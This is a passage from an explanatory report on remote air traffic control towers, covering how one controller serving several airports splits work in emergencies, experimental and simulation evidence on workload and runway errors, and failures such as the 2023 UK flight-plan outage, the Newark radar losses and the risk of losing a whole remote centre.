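EASA suggests that larger remote centres appoint a supervisor, but doesn't require it. The supervisor assigns airports and staff to modules, watches the traffic and weather for signs of overload, and splits airports between modules or combines them on one when necessary. In the example, the supervisor could send for a colleague, open a spare module and telephone the fire service and neighbouring units while the controller talks to the pilot. A centre can save a salary by not having a supervisor, but the supervisor is the person best placed to notice when a controller is too busy to ask for help.

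The colleague can also share the work at the same module, which avoids transferring an airport. EASA recommends asking for this support in good time, which means before the controller is overloaded. Handling telephone calls is the easiest task to pass on.

*Agent-based Safety Modelling and Simulation of Controlling Two Airports from One Remote*, Tudorica's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes what Irish controllers learned about dividing traffic from a large demonstration at Cork and Shannon airports. One controller could handle air and ground control at both airports only in light traffic. Splitting the work so that one controller handled air traffic at both airports and another handled ground traffic at both wasn't feasible, because they would have had to coordinate too much. It therefore seems better to divide the work by airport, so that one person knows everything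 that affects a given runway.

After the emergency, the supervisor can merge the airports back into one module. This requires another round of handovers, which can wait for a quiet period. The controller who handled the emergency may also need a break first. EASA recommends electronic flight records for centres that move airports between modules, so the receiving controller doesn't have to rebuild the list of flights by hand.

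### Coupled and separate radio frequencies

Each airport normally has its own radio frequency. In multiple mode, the provider can keep the frequencies separate or couple them with equipment that repeats everything said on one frequency over the others.

With separate frequencies, the controller hears the pilots at all the airports, but each pilot hears only the pilots at their own. A pilot at A may therefore start talking while the controller is listening to the crew of the damaged airliner at C. With coupled frequencies, all the pilots hear each other, so the pilot at A hears the emergency and knows to wait. The controller can also ask all pilots for silence with one call.

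Suppose pilots and the controller use each of the three frequencies 20% of the time. If the frequencies are separate and the calls are independent, the chance that both other frequencies are quiet when the pilot at C speaks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. So 36% of the calls from C begin while someone is speaking on another frequency. Coupling largely prevents these overlaps because pilots wait for a gap, so the pilot at C is more likely to have the controller's attention when speaking. But the shared frequency is busy 60% of the time, so the pilot is also more likely to have to wait before calling.

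The Überlingen collision shows the danger of having one controller work separate frequencies. The controller did not hear the Boeing crew's TCAS report on one frequency because of a call on the other.

Coupling can lead a pilot to respond to a clearance meant for someone at another airport. If A and C both have a runway 27, "cleared to land runway 27" could apply at either. EASA therefore advises providers to consider adding the airport's name to clearances where runways have the same or similar numbers. In the Irish demonstration, however, longer standard phrases took up much more radio time in busy periods. The callsign also identifies who a message is for, but a pilot under stress may miss it.

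According to EASA, trials in the SESAR research programme supported coupling the frequencies for aircraft but keeping those for ground vehicles separate. This seems sensible for emergencies, because a fire crew at C shouldn't have to listen to radio calls from a grass cutter at A. EASA also suggests giving vehicles at different airports different callsign series, such as numbers starting with 1 at one airport and 2 at another.

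After a split, the equipment also has to uncouple the frequencies. Otherwise, the colleague's calls to A and B will still reach the pilot at C, and two controllers who think they have separate channels will interrupt each other.

### The German experiment

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested splitting in a simulator in Braunschweig. Six working controllers from a northern European provider took part in three pairs. All were men, aged 25 to 37, with an average of about four years' experience. Each controlled three airports with a combined average of 28 movements an hour, including ground vehicles. The medium-sized airport had about half the traffic, and the two small ones had a quarter each. The simulations were always set in daytime with clear skies, and the frequencies for the three airports were coupled.

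The experiment had a two-by-two design. The controllers dealt with heavy traffic and with an aircraft emergency, each once without a handover and once while handing airports over to a colleague. They also took a turn as the receiving colleague in each kind of run.

The heavy-traffic runs lasted about 55 minutes, with a peak at all three airports after about 15 minutes and a bird strike at one of them after about 40. In those with a handover, a researcher acting as supervisor warned the controller of the peak five minutes ahead and asked him to hand over the airport that later had the bird strike. The emergency runs lasted about 40 minutes, and the controller learned after about 10 minutes that an aircraft in trouble would arrive at minute 25. In those with a handover, he kept that aircraft's airport and handed over the other two.

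The supervisor fetched the colleague from a break room. The colleague sat down at the second module, switched on the pictures and radio, and familiarized himself with the traffic. When he was ready, the first controller gave each item on a checklist and the second confirmed it. The first then gave up control, the second accepted it, and the first switched off the picture and radio for that airport. This took about 20 to 30 seconds per airport, depending on traffic and runway conditions, and radio calls could interrupt it. To move two airports, they went through the checklist twice.

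The controllers rated their workload every five minutes. In heavy traffic, their average rating was lower throughout the runs with a handover. It also no longer rose at the time of the bird strike, as expected, because the colleague was now handling it. The colleague's own workload didn't rise much either, so the handover didn't just move an overload from one person to another. In the emergency runs, the averages with and without a handover were about the same until the controller heard of the emergency, and then the average was lower with a handover.

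The ratings after each run were less favourable. One of two workload questionnaires showed a benefit from the handover in heavy traffic, but neither did in emergencies. Situation awareness rose slightly on one scale in heavy traffic and fell slightly on another in the emergency runs with a handover. There was no clear effect overall.

Nobody reported that safety had suffered, but efficiency did, and on average it was worst in the emergency runs with a handover. The most serious rating there was "very disturbing" delays, compared with "minor unpleasant" delays in emergencies without a handover. A planner would hope for the opposite, since emergencies are the main reason to split in a hurry.

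But the comparison isn't fair, because the emergencies were different. The aircraft had an engine failure in the runs with a handover and a sick passenger in the runs without one. An engine failure could lead to a fire and many casualties, so it may have seemed much more stressful even without a handover. The researchers changed the emergency so that participants wouldn't recognise it, but as a result we can't separate the effect of the emergency from that of the handover.

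With only six participants and large differences between them, the researchers reported descriptive results without statistical tests. The runs without a handover didn't overload the controllers, so the experiment can't show whether splitting helps a controller who is already overloaded. The warning of about 15 minutes was also long, since an aircraft whose engine fails on take-off may return within five.

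The experiment gives a believable estimate of how long the checklist takes, and it shows that working controllers could complete the procedure while running three airports. All participants considered handovers a suitable response to both kinds of difficulty. Some had very little confidence that they could manage the traffic alone.

### How long two handovers take

The two checklists take 40 to 60 seconds in total, but the colleague also needs time to arrive and study the traffic. In the following estimate, the checklist times come from the experiment and the other times are assumptions.

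| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to split and call a colleague | 15 s | 30 s |
| Colleague reaches the spare module | 60 s | 120 s |
| Colleague studies the traffic at A and B | 60 s | 180 s |
| Checklist for A | 20 s | 30 s |
| Checklist for B | 20 s | 30 s |
| Interruptions from radio calls | 0 s | 30 s |
| Total | 175 s | 420 s |

The split therefore takes about three to seven minutes. If the pilot reports the engine failure at 10:00, the controller hands over A and B sometime between 10:03 and 10:07, before the emergency landing at 10:12. But the turboprop lands at A at 10:04, so the original controller may still have to handle it. If the engine had failed just after take-off from C and the aircraft had returned in five minutes, a seven-minute split would have finished two minutes after it landed.

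Most of this time requires no attention from the first controller, because the colleague is walking or watching. The briefing does require attention, but it takes about a minute, and the controller can choose when to give it, for example just after the pilot has begun a checklist.

Having a colleague already in the room saves one or two minutes, while cutting both briefings in half saves 20 to 30 seconds. If that colleague is also already following airports A and B, they could take over both within one or two minutes of the decision to split. The controller can also save time by temporarily closing B to traffic and handing over only A, where aircraft are in the air.

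### Controlling two airports on an ordinary day

The Irish aviation authority funded a more detailed study of the normal workload. Kearney, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human Performance Assessment of a Single Air Traffic Controller Conducting Multiple Remote*, had five experienced controllers analyse the job of landing an airliner at Shannon while another departed from Cork, working from a remote tower in Dublin. They broke the job into 51 steps, 27 for Shannon and 24 for Cork, which the controller had to complete in 262 seconds. That is about one step every five seconds, so a 20 to 30 second checklist would take the time of four to six steps.

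The controllers also rated their workload on six scales. Higher numbers mean a heavier load on every scale except performance, which measures something different and hardly changed.

| Scale | Two airports, remote | One airport, conventional tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.8 | 37.8 |
| Physical demand | 31.7 | 28.5 |
| Time pressure | 74.3 | 33.8 |
| Performance | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Effort | 84.2 | 35.3 |
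| Frustration | 71.2 | 22.0 |

Time pressure rose by 40 points and mental demand by only nine. The separate tasks were apparently not much harder than usual, but there was far less time between them. That is worrying for emergencies, which add urgent tasks without removing any. The differences in time pressure, effort and frustration are too large to dismiss. However, the statistical tests overstate the certainty because they assume that 30 pairs of ratings from five people are independent.

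The controllers also looked for possible mistakes at each step. The two that raised concern were an incomplete scan of the runway and an inattentive one. Either could let an aircraft or vehicle onto a runway that another aircraft was about to use. Kearney and colleagues conclude that one controller can serve two airports with little traffic, but they studied only normal operations and warn that a critical event could overload the controller.

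Tudorica used a computer simulation of the same two airports to model how such mistakes could develop. In the scenario, one aircraft is waiting to enter the runway at Shannon and another at Cork, where a third has clearance to land and is between 30 seconds and three minutes from the runway. Tudorica assumed that the controller has a 1 in 5,000 chance of choosing the wrong frequency, and the same chance each of confusing two callsigns and of forgetting the landing aircraft.

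Of 1,000,000 runs, 1,159 included at least one error, and in 45 an aircraft entered the runway at Cork in front of one that was landing. In 17 of these, the landing aircraft was less than 40 seconds from touchdown, and in 12 it was less than 20 seconds from touchdown. Tudorica considers that the last 12 left the landing pilot no time to avoid a collision.

The controller had forgotten the landing aircraft in all 45 cases. Choosing the wrong frequency was more common. It happened 466 times in runs that ended without an aircraft entering the runway, and in 278 of these a pilot noticed the mistake and questioned it. The model had separate frequencies. Coupling them would remove the wrong-frequency errors but not the forgetting, which is more dangerous.

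The total of 45 may also be too low. In another 179 runs, the controller forgot the landing aircraft and the waiting pilot read back the clearance to enter the runway, but the run ended before anything happened. Tudorica couldn't tell whether those pilots would have waited for the landing aircraft to pass or rolled out in front of it.

Tudorica estimates that the scenario would occur about 5,000 times a year, so a million runs represent 200 years. The model predicts a runway incident of this kind about every four and a half years. That rate may be no worse than a conventional tower's. Between 2013 and 2019, Cork had two incidents in which the controller forgot a landing aircraft, or one every three and a half years. Two incidents are too few for a precise comparison, and the model's result depends on the assumed error rates. The controller in the model is also never busy with an emergency.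 If an emergency made forgetting ten times as likely, the model would produce roughly ten times as many incidents during emergencies.

Controllers sometimes forget aircraft when they are distracted. On 1 February 1991, a controller in Los Angeles told a commuter aircraft to wait on a runway and then cleared a Boeing 737 to land on it. A missing flight record for another aircraft had distracted the controller. The collision killed 35 people. The controller was handling traffic at only one airport, and the distraction was much smaller than an engine failure.

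SESAR's trials were more encouraging. EASA reports that they support having one person serve two "low-density" airports, where two aircraft are rarely moving at once. Some trials included three airports. The total amount and complexity of traffic generally affected workload more than the number of airports did, so two quiet airports could be easier to run than one busy one.

The number of airports probably matters more in an emergency. A controller with 20 movements an hour at one airport can close one runway and make one set of telephone calls. If the same traffic is spread over three airports and the controller closes a runway at one, the other two airports stay open, each with its own pilots, vehicles and neighbouring units.

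### Norway's live trial

Norway's airport operator, Avinor, was the first to use multiple mode with a digital tower in live service. Avinor's *Digital towers* gives the trial dates as 10 February to the end of September 2026 and says the national aviation authority approved the trial. It covered four pairs of airports: Rørvik and Namsos, Mehamn and Hasvik, Vardø and Berlevåg, and Røst and Svolvær. The centre in Bodø already served all eight remotely, so staff had experience of running them one at a time, as EASA recommends.

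One flight information officer served both airports in a pair. The officer can split a pair with a single handover, which is an advantage over groups of three. But stopping traffic at the second airport, the first of EASA's three responses, is harder for flight information officers than for controllers.

Avinor prepared by upgrading its systems, writing new procedures and training staff. ATC Network's *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials* reports that there were clear criteria for activating and deactivating multiple mode, but doesn't list them. Useful activation criteria might include the number of overlapping flights, the weather at both airports and the presence of a second officer. Weather is likely to matter for Vardø and Berlevåg because one storm could disrupt both airports, which lie on the exposed coast of the Barents Sea.

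Deactivating multiple mode needs particular care because it usually means splitting the airports between two officers. A rule that ends multiple mode as soon as an aircraft is in distress has no effect until a second officer has taken over the other airport, so the activation criteria have to guarantee that this officer will be available for as long as the mode is active. An air ambulance could also trigger a split at short notice because it may need priority over other traffic, even though it isn't usually in distress itself. Norway has more than 30,000 air ambulance movements a year.

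Avinor planned to evaluate the trial continuously with the aviation authority and the regional airline Widerøe. The trial can provide good evidence about routine work, such as how often officers look at the wrong airport or ask for a split, but much less about emergencies, because they are rare.

Suppose each of the eight airports has one serious aircraft emergency every two years, which makes about 2.6 emergencies over the trial's 233 days. If officers use multiple mode a quarter of the time, the expected number of emergencies during its use is only about 0.6, and there is a 53% chance of none. A trial without a serious problem would therefore be reassuring about ordinary days but would provide little evidence about an engine fire. Simulated emergencies, staged without warning and with different levels of traffic at the second airport, would provide better evidence.

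### Whether one person should serve several airports at once

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposed having one controller serve several airports at once because it feared disorientation, radio congestion and simultaneous complications at two airports. EASA accepts this arrangement, called multiple mode, but only when the workload and complexity are certain to be manageable. If that condition includes emergencies, it is very strict, because nobody can be certain when an engine will fail. In practice, a provider can meet it only by showing that another person will take over some of the work in time.

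There is some evidence for IFATCA's concerns. Kearney and colleagues identified incomplete runway scans, which fits the concern about disorientation. Irish controllers found it hard to tell Cork from Shannon at night, when few landmarks were visible. They wanted the screens to show outlines of the runways and taxiways, and EASA recommends labels that identify each airport. The Irish demonstration also supports the concern about the radio, because the noise was confusing when one controller worked four frequencies and monitored two more.

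The third worry, simultaneous complications, remains the most serious. DLR's participants coped with an emergency while serving three airports, but they had plenty of warning, good weather and at most a moderate workload. No result from Kearney and colleagues or Tudorica applies to a controller who is handling an emergency. This doesn't prove that multiple mode is unsafe, but the strongest part of IFATCA's objection is also the part that the case for multiple mode answers least well.

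Avinor argues that multiple mode makes the service more flexible and better able to cope with disruption, without reducing safety. The claims about flexibility and disruption are plausible, because if an officer falls ill, a colleague can merge the absent officer's airport with their own instead of closing it. Too little work is also a risk, because long periods with little to do can dull attention and skills. In DLR's heavy-traffic runs, the colleague who received a single airport had very little to do. A controller who normally handles one flight an hour may be slow to react when that flight is in trouble.

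Safe multiple mode saves fewer staff than it first appears to, which is the strongest practical objection to it. Eight airports need eight people on duty in single mode and only four if each person serves two airports, but someone also has to be free to take over an airport in an emergency. If each person can stay qualified for three airports, covering all eight takes three people on standby, which brings the total to seven and saves only one person.

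Two people on standby would be enough if they covered one airport in each pair. That makes six people in total, a saving of 25%, which is also the most that the SESAR Joint Undertaking claims for multiple mode. But half the time the emergency would be at the airport the standby person knows, so that person would have to take over the emergency itself. Staff on a break can provide some of this cover at no extra cost, as they did in DLR's experiment, if they stay close to the modules and someone with the right qualifications is always on site.

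## When equipment or the whole remote centre fails

A free colleague can take over an airport only if a working module can display that airport. A controller in a conventional tower who loses the surveillance display or the main radio can still look out of the window, but in a remote tower one broken data link can remove both a function and its fallback.

### Losing one function

A blank screen is the easiest video fault to handle because the controller notices it immediately. A frozen picture is more dangerous. If the picture of airport A freezes while the inspection van is beside the runway, the van will still appear to be beside the runway after it has driven onto it, and the controller may clear the turboprop to land.

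A delayed picture can mislead in the same way. EASA cites a technical standard that allows at most one second between an event and its appearance on the screen. At 120 knots, the turboprop moves 62 metres in that time. If the delay grows to five seconds, a van moving at 30 km/h can travel 40 metres and enter the runway while the screen shows it still approaching. EASA expects the equipment to let controllers detect frozen, late and corrupt images. For example, the cameras can stamp each image with the time, and the module can sound an alarm when the stamp is too far behind its own clock.

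Controllers have some fallback for most single functions. The ones below come partly from EASA's guidance and partly from ordinary tower practice.

| Lost function | What the controller can still use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | Zoom camera, surveillance display, position reports by radio | The zoom camera shows only a small area and may share the failed link |
| Radio to aircraft | Emergency radio, signalling lamp, messages through the approach controller | The lamp can convey only a few instructions |
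| Radio to vehicles | Telephone, signalling lamp, staff at the airport | Reaching a driver may take minutes |
| Control of runway lights | Staff at the airport who can switch them by hand | Someone has to be there |
| Surveillance display | Panorama, position reports | Cameras can't see through cloud |
| Labels on the picture | The picture without labels | The controller has to match callsigns to aircraft again |

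A controller without the panorama is in much the same position as a tower controller in thick fog. The van driver reports by radio that the runway is clear, the turboprop's crew report their distance, and the controller lets only one aircraft at a time use the runway. This works, but traffic moves more slowly, and the student pilot may have to land or leave before the turboprop arrives.

Radio failures are harder to cover from a distance. A controller in a conventional tower can pick up a handheld radio, but the signal from a handheld in a remote centre won't reach an airport 200 kilometres away. EASA therefore recommends an emergency radio with its own connection, at a different location from the main one. The signalling lamp is a last resort. A steady green light tells a pilot in the air to land, and a steady red one means give way and keep circling. The student in the circuit has a fair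 chance of seeing the lamp, but the turboprop's crew, eight miles out, probably won't. The lamp also needs a working data link, because the controller aims and lights it remotely.

EASA asks providers to consider these failures together as well as alone. The controller can manage without the panorama while the van driver answers the radio, or without the vehicle radio while the van is visible. If both fail, the controller can't tell whether the runway is clear and should send the turboprop around.

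EASA warns that controllers can come to depend on aids such as the labels for their awareness or for handling a certain amount of traffic, so losing the labels may still be serious, even though it looks like the mildest failure in the table. If a provider allows 20 movements an hour because the labels make that manageable, it needs a lower limit for when they disappear.

### One module and its airports

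In multiple mode, a fault at one airport can affect the service at the others. EASA wants providers to plan for systems failing at one, several or all of the connected airports.

Suppose one controller serves airports A, B and C, and only A's picture fails. The controller now has to ask for position reports at A and has less time to watch B and C. Handing A to a colleague would help, but if the fault is at the airport or in the link, the colleague will have no picture either and will be taking over unfamiliar traffic. It may be better to hand over B and C and leave A with the controller who saw its traffic before the picture failed.

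If the pictures from A and B fail together, perhaps because both links pass through the same telephone exchange, the controller must give two airports extra attention at once. Stopping traffic at one of them is probably safer than asking for position reports at both.

When all three fail at once, the most likely cause is the module. The controller can then move to a spare module, which EASA suggests considering, along with staff for it. Suppose a centre needs eight modules and each is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the rest. Without a spare, the centre has too few working modules 7.7% of the time. With a ninth module, it has too few only when two or more are out of order, which happens 0.34% of the time. But a spare module doesn't help when a camera or link is broken, and someone has to answer the pilots while the controller moves.

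### Losing the whole centre

A fire, a power failure or a network fault can disable every module in a centre at once. Airports that once had independent towers then lose their service together. Bodø serves 14 airports, so an evacuation there could affect all of them even though their runways are usable.

This matters most for flights that need somewhere else to land. An airliner normally carries enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate airport and have a final reserve, which is 30 minutes for jets and turboprops. Suppose the turboprop is bound for A, and its alternate is B, 15 minutes from A. It arrives over A with 45 minutes of fuel just as the centre that serves both airports fails. If the nearest independent airport is 40 minutes away, the crew will land there with five minutes of fuel left, and a strong headwind could use that up.

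EASA warns that a remote tower centre can become a single point of failure for airports that pilots would expect to use as alternates for each other. It wants providers to give airspace users enough information to choose a suitable alternate, and to prepare procedures in case a centre fails despite all preventive measures.

### Why two links can fail as one

EASA's main technical protection is to connect the airport and centre by two physically separate routes, with a third independent connection for the emergency radio. If both main links fail, the controller loses the picture but can still tell the turboprop's crew that the runway's status is unknown and pass them to the approach controller. EASA also wants a centre away from the airport to have power protection like the airport's own, which usually means batteries that keep the equipment running until a generator starts.

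Duplication works well against independent faults but not against common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several components meant to back each other up. Suppose each of two links is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose both cables run through the same duct, a digger cuts through it once every ten years, and repairs take 12 hours. This adds an average of 72 minutes a year with both links down, about 137 times as much as the independent faults.

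If p is the share of time each link is down on its own and c is the share of time the common cause disables both, the total loss is approximately:

**p² + c = 0.000001 + 0.000137**

Making each link ten times as reliable reduces the chance that both fail independently (p²) to almost nothing, but it doesn't change the chance that a single event cuts both (c). Adding a third cable in the same duct wouldn't help either. Routing one of the two cables elsewhere removes nearly all the shared risk, so the layout of the trenches matters more here than the quality or number of cables.

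The controller can also lose both links if the equipment that switches from the main link to the backup fails. If the main link is down for 0.001 of the time and the switch fails on one occasion in 20, the controller has no link for 0.001 × 0.05 of the time, or about 26 minutes a year, even if the cables run through different counties.

Centres in separate buildings can also share a fault. The communications problem behind the nationwide ground stop in the United States on 13 November 2026 affected all the country's en-route centres, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system, which they said caused a reboot and a crash. A standby centre would have been little use that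 afternoon if it depended on the same network.

Automatic monitoring gives staff a chance to act before a fault spreads. EASA recommends that it track the status of all equipment, grade each failure by severity and suggest a response. The technical supervisor sees everything, while the controller sees only what affects the traffic, so that alarms about power supplies don't hide one about the runway picture. Monitoring is less effective against tampering, because altered data may look normal. Even when it detects a failure, the cause may not be known until much later.

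### Britain, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for all UK airspace. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed.

The software takes each flight plan, works out which part of the route is in UK airspace and sends the details to controllers' workstations. The plan that stopped it was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied fully with international rules. A European system had added extra waypoints to the route before sending it to Britain. The British software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for a point near the exit that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected two of the added waypoints and then found DVL, the code for Deauville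 in France.

DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota. The match produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it wouldn't send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself too. Both were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

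The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. These would have protected them against a fire or a failed circuit, but both ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. NATS, the air traffic provider, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly intended for hardware faults. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one contained this combination of waypoints. NATS had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer missed part of the necessary logic.

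Staff then took over the work by hand. The automatic system typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could handle about 60. The Swanwick centre had seven terminals, so each could process about one plan every seven minutes. At that rate, handling 800 plans an hour would have taken about 93 terminals.

When the processing stopped, controllers' systems still held processed flight data for the next four hours, so nothing vanished from the screens. But the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes, speeds and levels, so staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air instead of adding new ones. NATS estimates that even if the systems stored more data, it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, because by then there would be more changes than staff could enter.

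From 11:00, the limit for all UK airspace was 360 flights an hour. It fell to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. NATS began easing the restrictions at 15:24 and lifted the last of them at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, but the panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

The repair took hours partly because a plan left the queue only once it had been processed successfully. The faulty plan therefore stayed at the front, and each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped. The engineer who could do a full restart was at home on a public holiday and took an hour and a half to reach the site. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, and NATS didn't call the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates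 that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

This is one of the clearest real examples of people taking over from automation in air traffic control, although they took over only the data processing, because controllers were handling the aircraft throughout. It went safely because the stored traffic data lasted long enough for staff to reduce traffic to a level they could handle, whereas a tower controller whose sequencing assistant fails has no such stored data.

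NATS calculated that restoring 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff for the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. Even if they could have prevented all the costs of the failure, these staff would have covered their own cost only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that manual entry couldn't reasonably provide a full backup, but wanted NATS to look for ways to delay and limit restrictions. The panel's recommendations on software assurance and on keeping backups different from each other address the cause more directly.

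### Newark, 2025

Newark's radar and radio failures left people with much less to fall back on. In July 2024, the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace from a facility on Long Island to one in Philadelphia. The computers that process the radar data stayed in New York and sent the picture to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines. Radio and radar both went through the New York facility, according to AviationPros' *Newark Controllers Fear for Safety at Airport*. Like controllers in a remote tower, those in Philadelphia depended on distant equipment to see aircraft and talk to pilots.

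On 28 April 2025, controllers handling Newark traffic lost radar and radio contact for about 90 seconds. AIN (2025) attributes the failure to a burnt copper wire. An FAA official told a Senate panel that the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). The FAA (2025) reported another 90-second loss at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May and a two-second loss of radio on 19 May. A line also failed on a weekend between those dates, but a software update prevented another radar outage, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* (2025).

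An aircraft at 250 knots travels more than six nautical miles in 90 seconds, about twice the distance that approach controllers usually keep between aircraft. A controller can't take over during that time because they can't give instructions. The crews can follow their last instructions, look outside and rely on TCAS. Every aircraft will have moved by the time the picture returns, and if the controller then needs even the 45 seconds that NASA's retired controllers took with a blank screen, the effective gap is more than two minutes.

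The failures also left fewer controllers available later. The FAA said that some had taken time off to recover from the stress and that it couldn't replace them quickly. A controller told NPR (2025) that colleagues had asked the FAA to reduce traffic after earlier outages. On 20 May, the FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour because of staff shortages, equipment problems and runway work. A contingency plan that relies on the same people after every failure may become less effective over time.

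In July 2025, the FAA moved the connection to a new fibre network with two separate paths, but on 21 September 2026 the Philadelphia facility lost both its primary and backup lines for hours. Funk (2026), in *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights*, reports that a switch failed on the primary line. When staff turned to the backup, they found that railway construction workers had cut the fibre. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. to just after 5:20 p.m.

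The switch failure and the cable cut were unrelated, so this wasn't a common-cause failure. The backup was already broken, apparently without anyone knowing. Separate routes don't protect against such hidden faults, so a provider also has to send traffic over the backup regularly or monitor it continuously, and treat its loss as urgent even while the main line still works.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation has since audited the move. According to Brodsky (2026), in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*, telecommunications outages at the Philadelphia facility rose by 28% after the move, but the inspector general did not clearly link the transfers to the outages of April and May 2025. The FAA transferred 12 controllers, but six of them had retired or left Philadelphia by October 2025, and the facility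 is now nearly 50% below its staffing target. The FAA had months to prepare this handover between facilities and offered some controllers as much as $100,000 to move. An emergency handover would have to rely on controllers already trained at the receiving facility.

### Contingency towers

A remote tower makes a good contingency tower because its cameras and radios at the airport can keep working when smoke fills the main tower. It can also cover a planned closure, for example while builders replace the main tower's windows.

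In a planned move, both towers can follow EASA's step-by-step transfer, and staff can choose a quiet hour and check the radios first. In an unplanned move, the outgoing controllers may have had to leave mid-sentence, without handing over. The standby controllers then have to find out from the approach controller and the pilots which aircraft are inbound and what each crew last heard.

Suppose a fire alarm empties the tower at an airport with 20 arrivals an hour. The controllers need two minutes to leave, ten to reach the standby facility, five to log in and check the pictures and radios, and five to take over the traffic from the approach controller. The airport has no controller for 22 minutes, during which about seven aircraft arrive. If a qualified crew is already at the standby facility, the gap is ten minutes and about three aircraft arrive. In both cases, the approach controller has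 to hold the arrivals or send them elsewhere. These times are assumptions, but they show why the location of the staff can matter more than the speed of the equipment.

Neighbouring centres can sometimes cover a much longer outage. On 26 September 2014, a contractor set fire to equipment at the en-route centre near Chicago, and the FAA needed more than two weeks to restore it. Neighbouring centres took over its airspace, and many of Chicago's controllers travelled there to help. This worked because en-route controllers depend on radar and radio, which the FAA could partly redirect. Controllers in a neighbouring tower can't see the affected airport's runway unless the necessary cameras and links are already installed.

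SESAR's research has also covered remote towers for contingency use. Trials of new towers often run in shadow mode, in which controllers at the new site watch live traffic while the main tower keeps control. These trials can show whether the picture is good enough, but not how long people take to move, settle down and understand the traffic after an alarm. Measuring that requires an unannounced drill, preferably with real controllers and simulated aircraft.

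A standby that nobody uses can also fail without anyone noticing, as the backup fibre in Philadelphia did. Suppose a contingency tower develops a hidden fault once every two years on average. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 21% of the time; if they test it monthly, about 2%. EASA recommends maintaining the standby so that it is continuously available, protecting it against unauthorised access, and regularly training the controllers who would work there.

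EASA also says that any relevant change to the main tower's hardware or software should be made at the standby. Controllers who arrive in a hurry should then find the displays they know. But identical software has the same faults, as the British failure showed, and installing an update at both sites on the same night could disable both. A provider could update the standby a week or two after the main tower, once it has seen that the new version works. The two sites would differ briefly, but that seems a minor drawback. Completely different software would protect better against a hidden fault, but it would cost more and be harder to use under stress.

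Providing a standby for a whole remote centre is harder. If a backup centre for Bodø had four modules, it could serve four of the 14 airports in single mode or eight in pairs, and the rest would have to close or manage without the service. Pairing would reopen more airports, but tired staff would have to work in multiple mode at an unfamiliar site during a major disruption.

### Redundancy and contingency

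In *Remote Towers* (2025), the international and European pilots' federations, IFALPA and ECA, argue that the industry relies too heavily on spare equipment. They accept that remote towers typically have three independent communication lines, but object that regulators and providers confuse this technical redundancy with operational contingency. Redundancy makes the loss of a centre less likely, but crews still need operational contingency so that they have somewhere to land if it happens.

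The paper points out that ICAO's rules on alternates assume that the alternate is independent of the destination. The associations want regulators to prohibit crews from choosing an alternate served by the same centre as the destination, unless a procedure gives them access to a runway without delay. They also want airlines and crews to know which centre controls which airports.

European pilots had raised much of this criticism in a consultation two years earlier, and regulators and providers had answered it. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-02* (2023) records the exchange. An EU rule on aeronautical information already addressed alternate airports served by the same centre. EASA considered it misplaced because it gave instructions to airlines in a rule meant for other organisations. Applied strictly, it could also prevent flights in regions where one centre serves every airport.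 EASA agreed that the issue needed attention but said solving it would require changing the law, not just the guidance. When the pilots added that remote towers might lower safety in general, EASA replied that they had given no concrete evidence.

Avinor, which runs the Norwegian centre, wanted regulators to treat a remote tower centre like an en-route centre or an approach unit, since these already serve several airports at once. The comparison is partly fair, because a regional approach unit can fail too and nobody requires every airport to have its own. But if an approach unit fails, tower controllers at the airports can still see the runway and tell a crew whether it is clear. When a remote tower centre fails, all its airports lose that last check unless somebody on the ground can provide it.

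The French authority argued that existing rules already required providers to study shared risks, such as a regional snowstorm or the loss of an approach unit. It wanted centres reliable enough that flights wouldn't have to be replanned, and it opposed making airlines carry extra fuel. A rough calculation supports its objection to extra fuel. Suppose a centre serves 14 airports with 41 movements a day each and fails for an hour once every five years. About 18 flights would be due to land during that hour. Protecting them with fuel alone would mean carrying extra fuel on over half a million flights over those five years, less those that already have an independent alternate.

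The argument about reliability is weaker. The British system had two of nearly everything, and Philadelphia lost both of its lines more than once. Even a centre that rarely causes delays may not be reliable enough for a crew to depend on with only 45 minutes of fuel left. The Swedish authority came closer to the pilots' view, asking for clearer guidance on both kinds of protection and warning that flights could run short of fuel if their destination and alternate depended on the same centre.

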